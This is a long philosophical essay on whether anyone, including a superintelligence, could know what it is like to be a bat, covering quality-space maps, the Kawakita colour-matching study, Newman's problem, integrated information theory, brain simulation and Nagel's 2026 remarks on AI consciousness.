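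*What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) discusses the version of quality space that the philosopher Austen Clark introduced in 1993. Clark's version is a metric space, meaning a set of points with a distance between every two of them. The points stand for qualities such as particular shades, and we can read the distances as degrees of difference. The distances must obey three rules. Two points are at distance zero only if they stand for the same quality. The distance from red to orange equals the distance from orange to red. And going from red to yellow by way of orange is never shorter than going directly.

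The philosopher David Rosenthal builds the map from the differences a creature can detect, such as the smallest difference between two shades that a person can see. He thinks perceptions can have qualities without being conscious, and that a perception becomes conscious only when the creature has a suitable thought about it. So if we mapped every difference a bat can detect, Rosenthal would say we had described the qualities of its perceptions but had not shown that the bat was conscious of any of them.

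A small example shows what such a map can and can't tell us. Suppose a bat hears three echoes, A, B and C, and we somehow know how different each pair seems to the bat:

- A and B: 2
- A and C: 2
- B and C: 1

The units don't matter, since doubling every number would describe the same three echoes. B and C seem fairly alike, and A differs equally from both. If B and C trade places, every distance stays the same, because A is 2 from each of them and they are still 1 apart. So if B came from a moth and C from a leaf, we couldn't tell from the map which was which.

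Now suppose that A and C are 2.5 apart. B and C can no longer trade places, because B is 2 from A and C is 2.5 from A. Swapping A and B would require 2.5 to equal 1, and swapping A and C would require 2 to equal 1. Moving all three round in a circle would work only if all the distances were equal. There are no other ways to rearrange three points, so each echo now has a unique place. B, for instance, is the only echo at distances 1 and 2 from the others.

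In mathematics, a symmetry, or automorphism, is a rearrangement that leaves every distance unchanged. Kleiner uses this idea to distinguish two approaches that people often confuse. A *structural* approach uses mathematics to describe experiences, and its maps may have symmetries. A *structuralist* approach also claims that each experience can be identified by its place in the map alone, which is true only if the map has no symmetries. Most spaces that scientists use have some. An empty plane, for example, is the same whichever way we turn it. Both dualists and physicalists can therefore draw maps of experience.

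For a map with symmetries, *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) proposes using ordinary scientific methods to study whatever the symmetries leave unchanged, and special mathematical methods to study the rest. In the first version of the example, ordinary methods could establish that two of the echoes are close together, but not which of the two is B.

### Matching colours without their names

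Studies that compare people's colour maps usually assume that my experience of a red patch corresponds to yours. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, did not assume this. They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported that they were colour-blind, and checked these reports with an online version of a standard test. The participants looked at pairs of colours and judged how different the two were. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 people at a time to make each map.

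To compare two maps, the researchers removed the names of the colours from both. A computer then paired each colour on one map with the colour on the other that had the most similar pattern of distances to its neighbours. After the pairing, the researchers put the names back and counted how often the computer had paired a colour with itself. They did this for 20 random pairs of groups in each kind of comparison.

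| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was among the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The method could work only because colours are unevenly arranged. If reds and greens could trade places without changing any distance, the computer would have had no basis for matching red with red. For most of the colour-blind participants, reds and greens probably looked much more alike, and this seems to have spoiled the match with the typical groups. An ordinary comparison, with the colour names left on, could easily have missed the problem, because the distances on one typical map and one colour-blind map had a correlation of 0.66, which sounds like fairly good agreement. A companion study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised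 alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, similarly found a correlation of 0.57 but correct matches for only 7.53% of the colours.

Kawakita and colleagues consider matching maps necessary but not sufficient for people to have the same experiences. They mention that the method can also match colour judgements from the language model GPT-4 with those of people with typical vision, but they don't claim that GPT-4 sees colours. They also warn that participants may judge partly by what they know about colours rather than by how the colours look.

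Because the maps describe groups, they could hide large differences between individuals. The University of Tokyo says the team plans to compare individuals next and wants to study other senses. Other researchers are already extending the approach. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a comparison of colour experience at different ages. Yusuke Moriguchi, who led the comparison, considers it a new way to study conscious experience in young children. In *Sport Qualia*, Kuwamizu, Miyazaki and colleagues (2026) propose using similarity judgements to find where the sensations of coaches, top athletes and beginners differ.

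### Whether a place on the map settles the quality

In the seventeenth century, John Locke described a case that philosophers now call the inverted spectrum. A tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to another, and grass looks to the first person the way a tomato looks to the second. Both learned to call tomatoes red, so they never discover the difference.

Kleiner points out that a swap of colours could stay hidden only if it were a symmetry. The best available map of human colour experience is very irregular. For instance, a strong yellow looks closer to white than a strong blue does. Someone whose yellows and blues were swapped would say the opposite, and we would notice. The success of the matching experiment supports this for groups of people with typical vision.

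But an inversion only rearranges qualities that both people have. It is harder to rule out a person whose colours are unlike any of ours but related to each other in the same way. Allen raises a possibility of this kind in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. If my red differs from yours, my other colours may differ too, and the relations between them can then be the same for both of us.

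The three echoes show that this doesn't depend on symmetry. The distances between them on the map are 2, 2.5 and 1, so each echo has its own place. Yet a musician could choose three tones that seem 2, 2.5 and 1 apart, and a painter could choose three colours that do too. The tones and colours would share a structure without symmetries, but nobody would think they were alike in quality.

A structuralist will answer that these maps are too small. Tones resemble other tones more than they resemble any colour, so a map that included both senses would put tones and colours in different regions. Kawakita and colleagues recommend adding comparisons between the senses because an experience with more known relations is easier to tell apart from every other. Some structuralists go further and hold that describing all of a thing's relations fully describes what it is. If they are right, two people whose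 complete maps matched could not differ in what their experiences are like. Neither person could notice a difference by comparing her own experiences with one another, so a structuralist can ask what the difference would consist in.

Lee defends structural descriptions but doesn't accept this. Lee thinks relations between experiences often depend on their qualities. On this view, orange seems closer to red than to green because of what the three colours are like, and without the qualities there would be nothing to compare. Structuralists say the reverse, that orange is the quality it is because of its relations to other colours. Judgements of similarity can't show which view is right, because both predict the same map of similarities.

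A very simple creature makes the structuralist view hard to believe. Suppose its only sensation is a pain that never varies. Its map is a single point. Another creature that only ever feels an unvarying tickle has the same map. Yet it seems obvious that their experiences differ, and that it would be worse to be the first creature. The structuralist could deny that sensations this simple are possible. Or she could add further relations, such as pain making the creature pull away, but she would then be defining pain partly by what it does and would have to answer Nagel's objection to functionalism.

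### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman, replying to Bertrand Russell's view of physics, raised a difficulty for anyone who claims to know only the structure of something. In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner applies the objection to experience.

We can declare that the "distance" between a white teacup and a blue one is 2, between the white and a green one 2.5, and between the blue and the green 1. In mathematics, a relation is just a list of which things go together, so this relation exists as soon as the cups do. The cups now have the same structure as the bat's three echoes, and we could do the same with any three things. So if a scientist says only that *some* relation gives a bat's experiences a certain structure, she has told us no more than how many experiences there are.

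The natural answer is to specify the relation. The distances between colours are supposed to show how different the colours look, and we can explain this to participants in an experiment. Kleiner thinks this doesn't work for animals, because we share no language with them in which we could point out the relation. Lee's structural facts are more informative than the bare claim about teacups, since some of them are about similarity between experiences. But a human can understand what it would be for two echoes to seem similar to a bat without knowing how to recognise that relation in a bat.

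Kleiner and Ludwig propose a stricter definition that would exclude the teacups. A structure belongs to experience only if some feature of the experience changes exactly when the structure does. Suppose a bat hears B and C together, and then a new echo replaces C. If the new echo is further from B on the map, the two echoes should seem more different to the bat than before, and if it is at the same distance, they should seem just as different as before. But when we declare a new distance between two teacups, nothing else about them changes.

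Kleiner acknowledges a weakness in the definition. It identifies a structure by the changes that preserve it, but if a map has no symmetries, the only rearrangement that preserves it is leaving everything where it is. Neither the map with distances 2, 2.5 and 1 nor one with distances 2, 2.8 and 1 has any symmetries, so we can't tell from symmetries alone which is correct. The definition is therefore least helpful for maps without symmetries, which are the ones structuralists need.

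### Deriving the structure from causes

The approaches discussed so far start from judgements or behaviour. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is meant to derive the structure of an experience from the causes and effects inside a system.

The theory starts with a set of elements, such as neurons, in a particular state. The next step is to calculate, for each group of them, how far the group's present state limits what the elements could have been doing just before and what they could do next. If the whole group sets limits that its parts would not set separately, it contributes a *distinction*. Two distinctions are *related* if they concern some of the same elements in the same states. Together, the distinctions and relations make up what Tononi and his colleagues call a Φ-structure (Φ is the Greek letter phi). They ascribe experience only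 to the set of elements that is more integrated than any set overlapping with it, which roughly means that it would lose the most from being cut in two. They identify the character of the experience with that set's Φ-structure.

If the theory is right, what an echo is like for a bat follows from how the relevant neurons are connected and what state they are in. Nobody could do the calculation for a real bat, because even twenty neurons form more than a million groups. But in principle we could use the theory to work out what Lee thought we could not learn from the physical facts, such as how many ways an experience varies.

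The calculation would give a zoologist only a mathematical structure. She would still need to know which part corresponded to the loudness of the echo and which to its direction. David Chalmers calls this the theory's Rosetta Stone problem, after the inscription that helped scholars read Egyptian hieroglyphs. Kleiner thinks Newman's problem makes this worse. If the theory claims only that some relation among the bat's experiences has the calculated structure, there is nothing to translate, because any set of experiences of the right size would fit.

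In 2019 Andrew Haun and Tononi attempted one such translation. They argued that a grid of neurons specifies a structure with overlapping and nested parts, like the regions of the space we seem to see around us. Kleiner considers this a first step but notes that no one has yet linked the theory to the maps that psychologists obtain from people's judgements. Such a link would be evidence for the theory. If someone could calculate from a person's visual cortex, before asking the person, that yellow should lie closer to white than blue does, we would have some reason to trust the same calculation for a bat. A structuralist would say that we then knew what the bat's experience is like, while others would say that we knew only how the experience is arranged.

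### What a map of a bat's echoes would need

Until then, we would have to base a map of a bat's echoes on its behaviour. Measurements of the smallest differences a bat can detect, like Simmons's, are a useful start, but they don't cover larger differences, such as whether a moth's echo seems to a bat more like a leaf's or a wall's.

An experimenter could play a bat three echoes and reward it for choosing the odd one out, but this alone would not distinguish the two versions of the three-echo map. B and C are closest together on both versions, so A is the odd one out whether the distance between A and C is 2 or 2.5. To tell the versions apart, the experimenter could reward the bat for responding to A and then see how often it also responded to B and to C. If it responded to B more often, B would presumably seem more like A to the bat than C would.

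The experimenter would have to test every pair in both directions. A bat that had learned to respond to A might often respond to B, while one that had learned to respond to B hardly ever responded to A. No metric map could fit those results, since the distance between two points has to be the same both ways. Twenty echoes make 190 pairs, so ten trials in each direction would total 3,800. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 trials from each person to map 93 colours reliably. Pooling the results of many bats would save time but hide differences between individuals, and it would make little sense to pool species that use quite different calls.

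The experimenter would also need to vary the echoes in delay, pitch, roughness and direction, and should repeat some tests while the bats are hunting, in case the map changes with what a bat is doing. If structuralists are right that an experience gets its character from all its relations to other experiences, the map would have to include sights and smells too.

Even a complete map would be evidence about the bat's experience only if echoes that the bat treats alike also seem alike to it. The earlier experiments on bats have the same limit. Human echolocators could help, because they can do the bat's task without speaking and then say how different the echoes seemed. If people's choices and reports gave the same map, it would be more reasonable to trust the bat's choices as a guide to its experience, although the link between choices and experience might still differ between bats and people.

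Kleiner suggests that we might one day use structural facts to create experiences that approximate a bat's. A zoologist with a reliable map of how different echoes seem to a bat could choose sounds that seem equally different to her, and listen to them. If structuralists are right, her experience would get closer to the bat's as she matched more of its relations. Otherwise, she might match every relation and still hear something quite unlike what the bat hears.

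## Whether a superintelligence could model both human and bat experience

A human zoologist may be unable to know what a bat's experience is like only because she has a human brain. She can't keep track of every neuron in a bat, and she can't have a bat's experience and then compare it with her own. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human mind, might do both. If it could model a person and a bat completely, it might know what an echo is like for the bat and what a sunset is like for the person, and be able to say how the two differ. Nagel would then have identified a limit of human brains rather than a limit on what a physical theory can include.

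### Grown circuits and giant minds

Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, calls the obstacle to knowing what it is like to be a bat "mostly a technological barrier". Özkural supposes that sonar gives a bat a detailed, rapidly changing, nonvisual three-dimensional scene, and that perceiving such a scene requires special circuits. Surgeons might one day grow those circuits in a human brain and connect them to sonar equipment in the patient's body. The patient would then perceive by sonar, although Özkural concedes that the patient might have to be a bat to know *exactly* what a bat experiences.

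Jason Resch imagined a "Jupiter brain" in *BATS (was:Qualia and communicability)* (2021), a mailing-list argument with John Clark. This planet-sized computer could hold different brain states in mind and compare them as we compare two faces. Clark replied that we are far more intelligent than ants and still don't know what it is like to be one. He thought more intelligence would only make a mind less like ours, so he saw no reason why a Jupiter brain should know what it is like to be us.

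Resch pointed out that our ignorance of what it is like to be an ant doesn't show what somebody who comprehended its whole brain would know. Nobody has ever done that, since an ant's brain has hundreds of thousands of neurons and tens of millions of connections, and a person can keep perhaps five or ten facts in mind at once. Clark gave a better answer, which was that comprehending the whole brain would only let the machine predict what the ant will do. Whether it would gain anything more depends on what we mean by modelling a mind.

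### How many bits a brain could need

Someone might doubt that any machine could hold a complete model of a brain. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein worked out an upper limit on how much information a region can contain, given its size and energy. For an object whose energy is all in its mass, the limit is:

bits ≤ 2.58 × 10⁴³ × mass in kilograms × radius in metres

A human brain of 1.4 kilograms fits in a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres, so a complete description of it needs at most about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. A bat's brain of 0.3 grams, with a radius of 5 millimetres, needs at most about 4 × 10³⁷ bits, about 65,000 times fewer. If a computer could store one bit in each atom of silicon, the human description would need a cube about 37 kilometres across, and the bat's would need one about 900 metres across. Jupiter has about sixteen billion times the mass of the larger cube.

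A living brain is far below these limits. It is mostly water, and specifying the state of every molecule in 1.4 kilograms of water at room temperature takes roughly 6 × 10²⁶ bits, which would fit in less than 30 kilograms of silicon at one bit per atom. A simulation might not need to include molecules at all. In the same discussion, Bruno Marchal noted that we can't know the right level of detail. Some people would simulate only the neurons, while others would add the glial cells that support them, or even the microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

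So a large enough memory could hold complete physical descriptions of both brains. But the bound limits only the length of those descriptions. A zombie bat, physically identical to a conscious bat but without experience, would take as many bits to describe. If physicalists are right, the description already determines what an echo is like for the bat, so the experience needs no extra bits. Dualists hold that a physical description leaves the experience out, in which case more memory would not add it.

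### Five things a machine could do with the model

A machine that had a complete description of a bat could use it in several ways, which need different assumptions.

| Feat | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the bat | Say which way it will turn when a moth dodges | The bat's behaviour follows closely enough from its physical state and surroundings |
| Describe its experience | Say which of two echoes seems to the bat more like a third | A known theory correctly links brain states to experiences, or at least to their structure |
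| Simulate its brain | Compute each state of the neurons from the one before | The simulation includes every detail that affects the neurons |
| Instantiate its experience | Undergo what the bat undergoes, or contain something that does | Processes in the machine are of a kind that is enough for that experience |
| Remember the experience alongside a human one | Recall an echo and a sunset and compare them | The machine is itself conscious, and the experience survives the move into a mind that isn't a bat's |

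A machine could predict and simulate a bat even if it had no experience of its own. It might also describe the bat's experience, although Lee doubts that anyone could derive even the structure of an experience from physical facts. The reply to Nagel, however, is that a superintelligence could know both human and bat experience and compare them. To do that, it would have to remember both what an echo is like for a bat and what a sunset is like for a human. This does not follow from the claim that a large enough computer could simulate a bat.

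### Whether a simulated bat would hear anything

Simulating a storm doesn't make the computer wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. Whether a simulated mind would have experiences depends on whether experience is more like rain or more like addition. Özkural suggests in a note that simulated rain might still be wet for observers inside the simulation. That would help only if those observers could feel wet, which is the question at issue.

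Functionalists think experience is more like addition, since they define experience by causes and effects that a computer can copy. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, like Chalmers, thought a person's experience would not change if electronic parts took over the work of the neurons one by one. John Searle thought it would gradually vanish. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, sided with Moravec. He argued that a perfect simulation of a person would say it was conscious, and he saw no reason to think it would be lying.

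Özkural finds Minsky's argument convincing but sees a gap in it. Experience might accompany the brain's electrical signals and still be a physically distinct process that the electronic parts would not reproduce. Because the simulation copies the signals that make a person say they are conscious, it would then say the same of itself, and would be mistaken without lying. Özkural also mentions anaesthetics and psychedelic drugs, which change people's experience by changing their brain chemistry. The drugs may do this by altering the signals, or the chemistry may itself be part of the experience.

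Özkural's own answer relies on pan-experientialism, the view that every physical system has some experience, though few have minds. On this view, a simulated brain certainly experiences something. Its experience has the same structure as the original's but a different "texture", because it consists of different physical states. Özkural compares this to transferring a 35mm film to a digital format, which keeps the pictures but changes the medium. The simulated person wouldn't notice the change, because when she remembered a scene from before the transfer, she would re-create it in the new texture.

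This is a problem for the idea that the barrier is mostly technological. Suppose a superintelligence simulates a bat and a person on the same chips and compares them. If Özkural is right, it compares two digital experiences whose textures differ from those of the originals, and asking the simulated person wouldn't reveal the difference. If integrated information theory is right, the structure would be missing too, because the parts of an ordinary computer chip don't affect one another as a bat's neurons do, even when the chip is simulating those neurons.

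### Whether the host would know what the simulated bat feels

Even if the simulated bat hears echoes, it doesn't follow that the superintelligence running the simulation knows what hearing them is like. Similarly, a woman in late pregnancy keeps alive a baby that may be able to hear and feel, but she doesn't feel what the baby feels.

Searle's Chinese room thought experiment raises the same issue about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Many defenders of AI answered that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. If they are right, a superintelligence could carry out every step of the bat simulation without sharing the simulated bat's experience, just as the man follows the rules without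 understanding Chinese.

The superintelligence would have to connect the simulation to its own memory and thought. In his exchange with Clark, Resch proposed that a giant mind might reconfigure parts of itself to produce the experience directly, and then extract memories that the rest of the mind could understand. A weak connection, which sent messages like "loud echo from the left", would give the superintelligence only a better description. A strong one would make the echo part of its own experience, but the result would depend on how much else of the bat was included. Brent Meeker raised this problem about a plan to send signals from a bat's brain to a human's, which he thought would fail because the human couldn't act as a bat. A brain may be unable to make sense of signals it can't relate to its own touch and movement.

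Clark thought that no such plan could work. He said that if Resch turned into a bat, Resch still wouldn't know what it was like, because he would no longer be Resch. Clark seems to overlook the possibility that Resch could turn back and remember. Marchal reported that on about four occasions he had woken with memories of two separate streams of consciousness, as if he had dreamed two dreams at once. He cited a suggestion that this can happen when the connection between the brain's hemispheres is still asleep. One man's memories of his dreams are weak evidence, but they make it easier to see how a mind could remember two experiences it never had together.

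The memory might not be faithful. A bat presumably never compares an echo with a sunset, and if structuralists are right, an echo would feel slightly different to a mind that could. An adult's memories of being four have a similar problem, and we don't usually think they're worthless. But they come from experiences she had as a child, whereas the superintelligence has to construct its memory of being a bat. It could check that the memory matched the physical trace that sonar leaves in a bat's brain. To conclude that the memory also *felt* right, it would need to know which features of the trace matter, and a simulation doesn't supply that knowledge.

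### What intelligence alone cannot supply

In *Limits of Intelligence*, McGinn argues that "no amount of clever thinking" will tell a human being what it is like to be a bat, because we can know what an experience is like only if we are similar to the creature that has it. Other knowledge doesn't require this similarity, since we can know what an elephant is without being at all like one. McGinn's example is the Organians, aliens from *Star Trek* who are supposed to be as far above us in intelligence as we are above an amoeba. Even they seem baffled by human psychology, and he suggests that this is because they can't put themselves in our place.

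McGinn says that we are "cognitively closed" to the bat's experience. In a 1989 paper, he called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a concept of that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the properties of electrons, which exist all the same. McGinn thought that humans are closed to the property of the brain that explains consciousness. When we introspect, we are aware of our experiences but not of the brain, and when we look at a brain, we see tissue but no experience. He believed that the explanation is not miraculous, but that we are the wrong kind of creature to find it.

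Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a superintelligence that formed concepts in other ways might find an explanation that we can't. But the 1989 paper also contains an argument about the bat that would apply to any mind. On this argument, a theory that explained how a bat's brain produces its experience would have to mention that experience, so anyone who understood the theory would grasp what the experience is like. If grasping this requires having had similar experiences, even a superintelligence would need a sonar sense before it could understand the theory.

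The argument assumes that the theory must use a concept of the echo that only creatures with similar experiences can have. A theory might instead refer to the bat's experience by its structure, or explain in general how brains produce experiences without describing what each one is like. Nagel seems to hope for a theory of this kind.

A superintelligence might have less experience in common with a bat than we do. McGinn argues in *Do Bats Know What it is Like to be Human?* that bats know what human sensations are like, because we have no sense that they lack, but don't know what it is like to do mathematics or philosophy. One of his readers suggested that AI may know what human reasoning is like but not human sensation. McGinn agreed, provided the AI is conscious and its intelligence is like ours. A zoologist has been hungry and seen the sky at dusk, as a bat has, but a machine that had only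 ever reasoned would have had neither experience.

It seems odd, though, to say that bats *know* what it is like to be human, when a bat has presumably never wondered about us. A bat may have experiences like ours, but to know what ours are like, it would also have to think of them as ours. The superintelligence could easily think of them that way, but it would lack the experiences themselves.

McGinn is not sure whether his similarity principle applies only to consciousness. Perhaps nobody can know what morality is without being moral, or what space is without being in space. He also doubts that any mind could be vastly more intelligent than ours, because there is only so much to know, and he guesses that we are about nine tenths of the way there. Recent progress makes this hard to believe. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, calls AI's advances in mathematics over a few weeks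 "staggering". But McGinn's principle doesn't depend on his guess, since it would apply to a mind of any intelligence.

### A machine that gives itself the experience

McGinn himself says that we could get round the problem by giving the experiences to whoever wants to understand them. A superintelligence might do this for itself. It could build a copy of a bat's auditory system into its own mind, use it in flight and keep the memories. Nagel's argument doesn't rule this out, because the machine would have taken up the bat's point of view.

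Commenters on *Other minds and bats*, a blog post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, argued about whether this reply concedes Nagel's point. One said that reductionism fails if you must instantiate a brain state to understand it fully, because reductionists claim that a theory can explain everything. Another replied that a theory can explain and predict a state without putting the reader's brain into it. To enter the state, the second commenter said, you would need something like a JTAG port, which gives engineers direct access to the inside of a chip. The first asked why anyone would want to enter the state unless they learned something by doing so.

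Armstrong has also described an AI version of Jackson's Mary. A program designed to learn from rewards has never received one. It may know everything about how its reward channel works and watch identical programs receive rewards, but this knowledge doesn't give it a reward. Similarly, knowing all about a mental state doesn't put anyone in that state. Everything in the example is physical, and the example works even if the program isn't conscious.

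This is a good answer to the complaint that a physical theory fails to *convey* an experience, but it is less helpful about what Mary learns. She seems to find out something about other people when she sees the tomato, whereas the program seems to gain no new information about the other programs from its first reward, because it already had complete information about what they had received and what they did as a result.

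We could test what the superintelligence can derive by having it write down everything it can deduce about what the echo would be like before it changes itself. It would then have the experience and see whether it had anything to add. Given his later view, Jackson should expect it to have nothing to add, while Loar would expect it to gain a new concept. The result would be hard to interpret, because a machine that gained a new way of thinking about a known fact might report it as a new fact. But if the machine could find out what the echo is like only by changing itself, then a complete physical model was not enough for it to know.

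That would concede Nagel's claim that understanding an experience requires the right point of view, but not that physicalism is false. The superintelligence builds the auditory system from a physical specification and expects the experience to follow, as it would if physical facts *fix* experience. But a dualist who believes that laws connect brains with experiences would expect the same result. Having the experience also would not explain it, since the superintelligence might know exactly what this arrangement of neurons feels like and still have no idea why it feels like that.

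### How to test a vampire

Armstrong's post is about how we could check if a superintelligence claimed to know what it is like to be a bat and what it is like to be human. He calls anyone for whom this claim is true a "vampire".

We can't rely on asking the vampire to describe being a bat, because it might know and be unable to explain it in human terms. We could transplant its brain into a bat's body and watch how it behaved, but it might have learned to act like a bat without knowing what it is like to be one. Armstrong suggests looking at how the vampire got its knowledge. If it is an expert on bat behaviour who is also interested in sonar and paragliding, a good performance would be weak evidence. Suppose instead that it has spent years studying how bat brains work but has never seen a living bat, a nature documentary or even a photograph of a bat. Or suppose that it learned from another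 vampire, and a recording shows they discussed only mental states, never behaviour. If it then behaved correctly in a bat's body, Armstrong would count this as strong evidence that it knew what it is like to be a bat.

The source of the knowledge matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we start by giving the vampire's claim a 1% chance of being true, and a real vampire would pass the test nine times out of ten. If an impostor who has studied bat behaviour would pass eight times out of ten, a pass raises that chance only to about 1.1%. If an impostor who knows nothing about bat behaviour would pass one time in a hundred, a pass raises it to about 48%.

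The test would be much less useful for a superintelligence. If it has a complete model of a bat's brain, it can work out from the signals to the muscles how the bat will fly, without having seen a photograph. We couldn't keep it ignorant of bat behaviour unless we also kept it ignorant of the brain. An impostor would pass about as often as a real vampire, so a pass would be almost no evidence either way.

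A commenter on *Other minds and bats* described a similar problem with a woman's claim that she could visualise four dimensions. When asked how many corners a tesseract (a four-dimensional cube) has, she tried to count them and lost track. The commenter noted that a correct answer would have shown very little, because anyone can multiply 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 to get 16 without visualising anything.

Failing the test would not prove much either, because someone can know what an echo is like without knowing how to hunt moths. Another commenter had learned to echolocate over three or four weekends by paying attention to echoes in closets, empty rooms and streets. Afterwards he sometimes noticed a post or a window by its sound before he turned to look. He thought he had discovered what it is to be an echolocator, but he didn't expect to pass the vampire test.

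The transplant causes another problem. Once the vampire's brain is in the bat's body, it receives echoes, so if it comes to know what they are like, it may have learned this during the test. A pass would show at most that the vampire could use what it had learned about a bat's mental states to behave as a bat does. To find out whether it had ever had those states itself, we would have to examine how it was built. One commenter asked about a person whose brain activity becomes bat-like when she imagines being a bat. That would be interesting evidence about a human, whose brain is fairly similar to a bat's, but it would be harder to know what to look for in a computer.

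### What Nagel says about machines

In November 2026, after winning the Berggruen Prize for Philosophy and Culture, Nagel told *Wired* that it is "just ridiculous" to take seriously the question of whether today's AI systems are conscious or might soon be. Leiter Reports' *Thomas Nagel on the “ridiculous” idea that AI can be “conscious”* (2026) quotes the interview at length. Nagel said that bats are conscious even though we can't imagine their sonar experience, but that AI systems produce only language, which "by itself is not a natural manifestation of consciousness". According to Gardels (2026), in *The 2026 Berggruen Philosophy Prize Goes To Thomas Nagel*, he thinks the question he asked about bats cannot be asked about AI.

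The point about language applies to chatbots, but not to a machine that simulated a bat, which would produce simulated shrieks and wingbeats instead of sentences. But Nagel also objected that people who take conscious AI seriously assume it doesn't matter what a mind is made of. He thinks it much more likely that only certain kinds of physical process go with experience, and that data centres "have absolutely nothing in common with the physical character of a nervous system". If so, a computer could simulate a bat perfectly without having the bat's experience. This fits his account of thirst, since a program that copied the effects of the central brain state would not be in that state.

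Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says that some philosophy professors called Nagel's certainty "terrible" and "bizarre" while others defended him. The philosopher Brian Leiter wrote on his blog that he was "basically with Nagel on this issue", although he strongly disagrees with Nagel on others. He invited readers to explain why Nagel might be wrong.

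Nagel's certainty is hard to reconcile with some of his other statements. In 1974 he allowed that anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences. He also told *Wired* that we know so little about how consciousness arises, even in the human brain, that it is premature to think we could now create it in something else. That conclusion is reasonable, but the same ignorance should make us hesitate to say that a machine could not be conscious.

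Other researchers reach a similar conclusion more cautiously. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) holds that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. They think silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious.

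Fleming objects that they use "intelligence" for anything a mind can do. On that definition, whatever a machine does counts only as evidence of intelligence, so no experiment on its abilities could show that it is conscious. He and Nick Shea think experiments should also decide which mental functions need biological detail. It seems arbitrary to Fleming to suppose that consciousness might need such detail but planning and imagination could not. And if scientists found the detail that matters, engineers might be able to reproduce it in a computer.

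A superintelligence could try to find out what an echo is like to a bat before anyone settles whether a physical theory would include experience. Nagel doesn't rule out consciousness in life forms physically and chemically quite different from us, provided they have something like a nervous system. So the machine could grow a bat's neurons and attach them to itself, much as Özkural's surgeons would. If Nagel is right, the living tissue might experience the echo, but the silicon would not. The machine could then describe the tissue in extreme detail and still know no more than a zoologist about what the echo was like.
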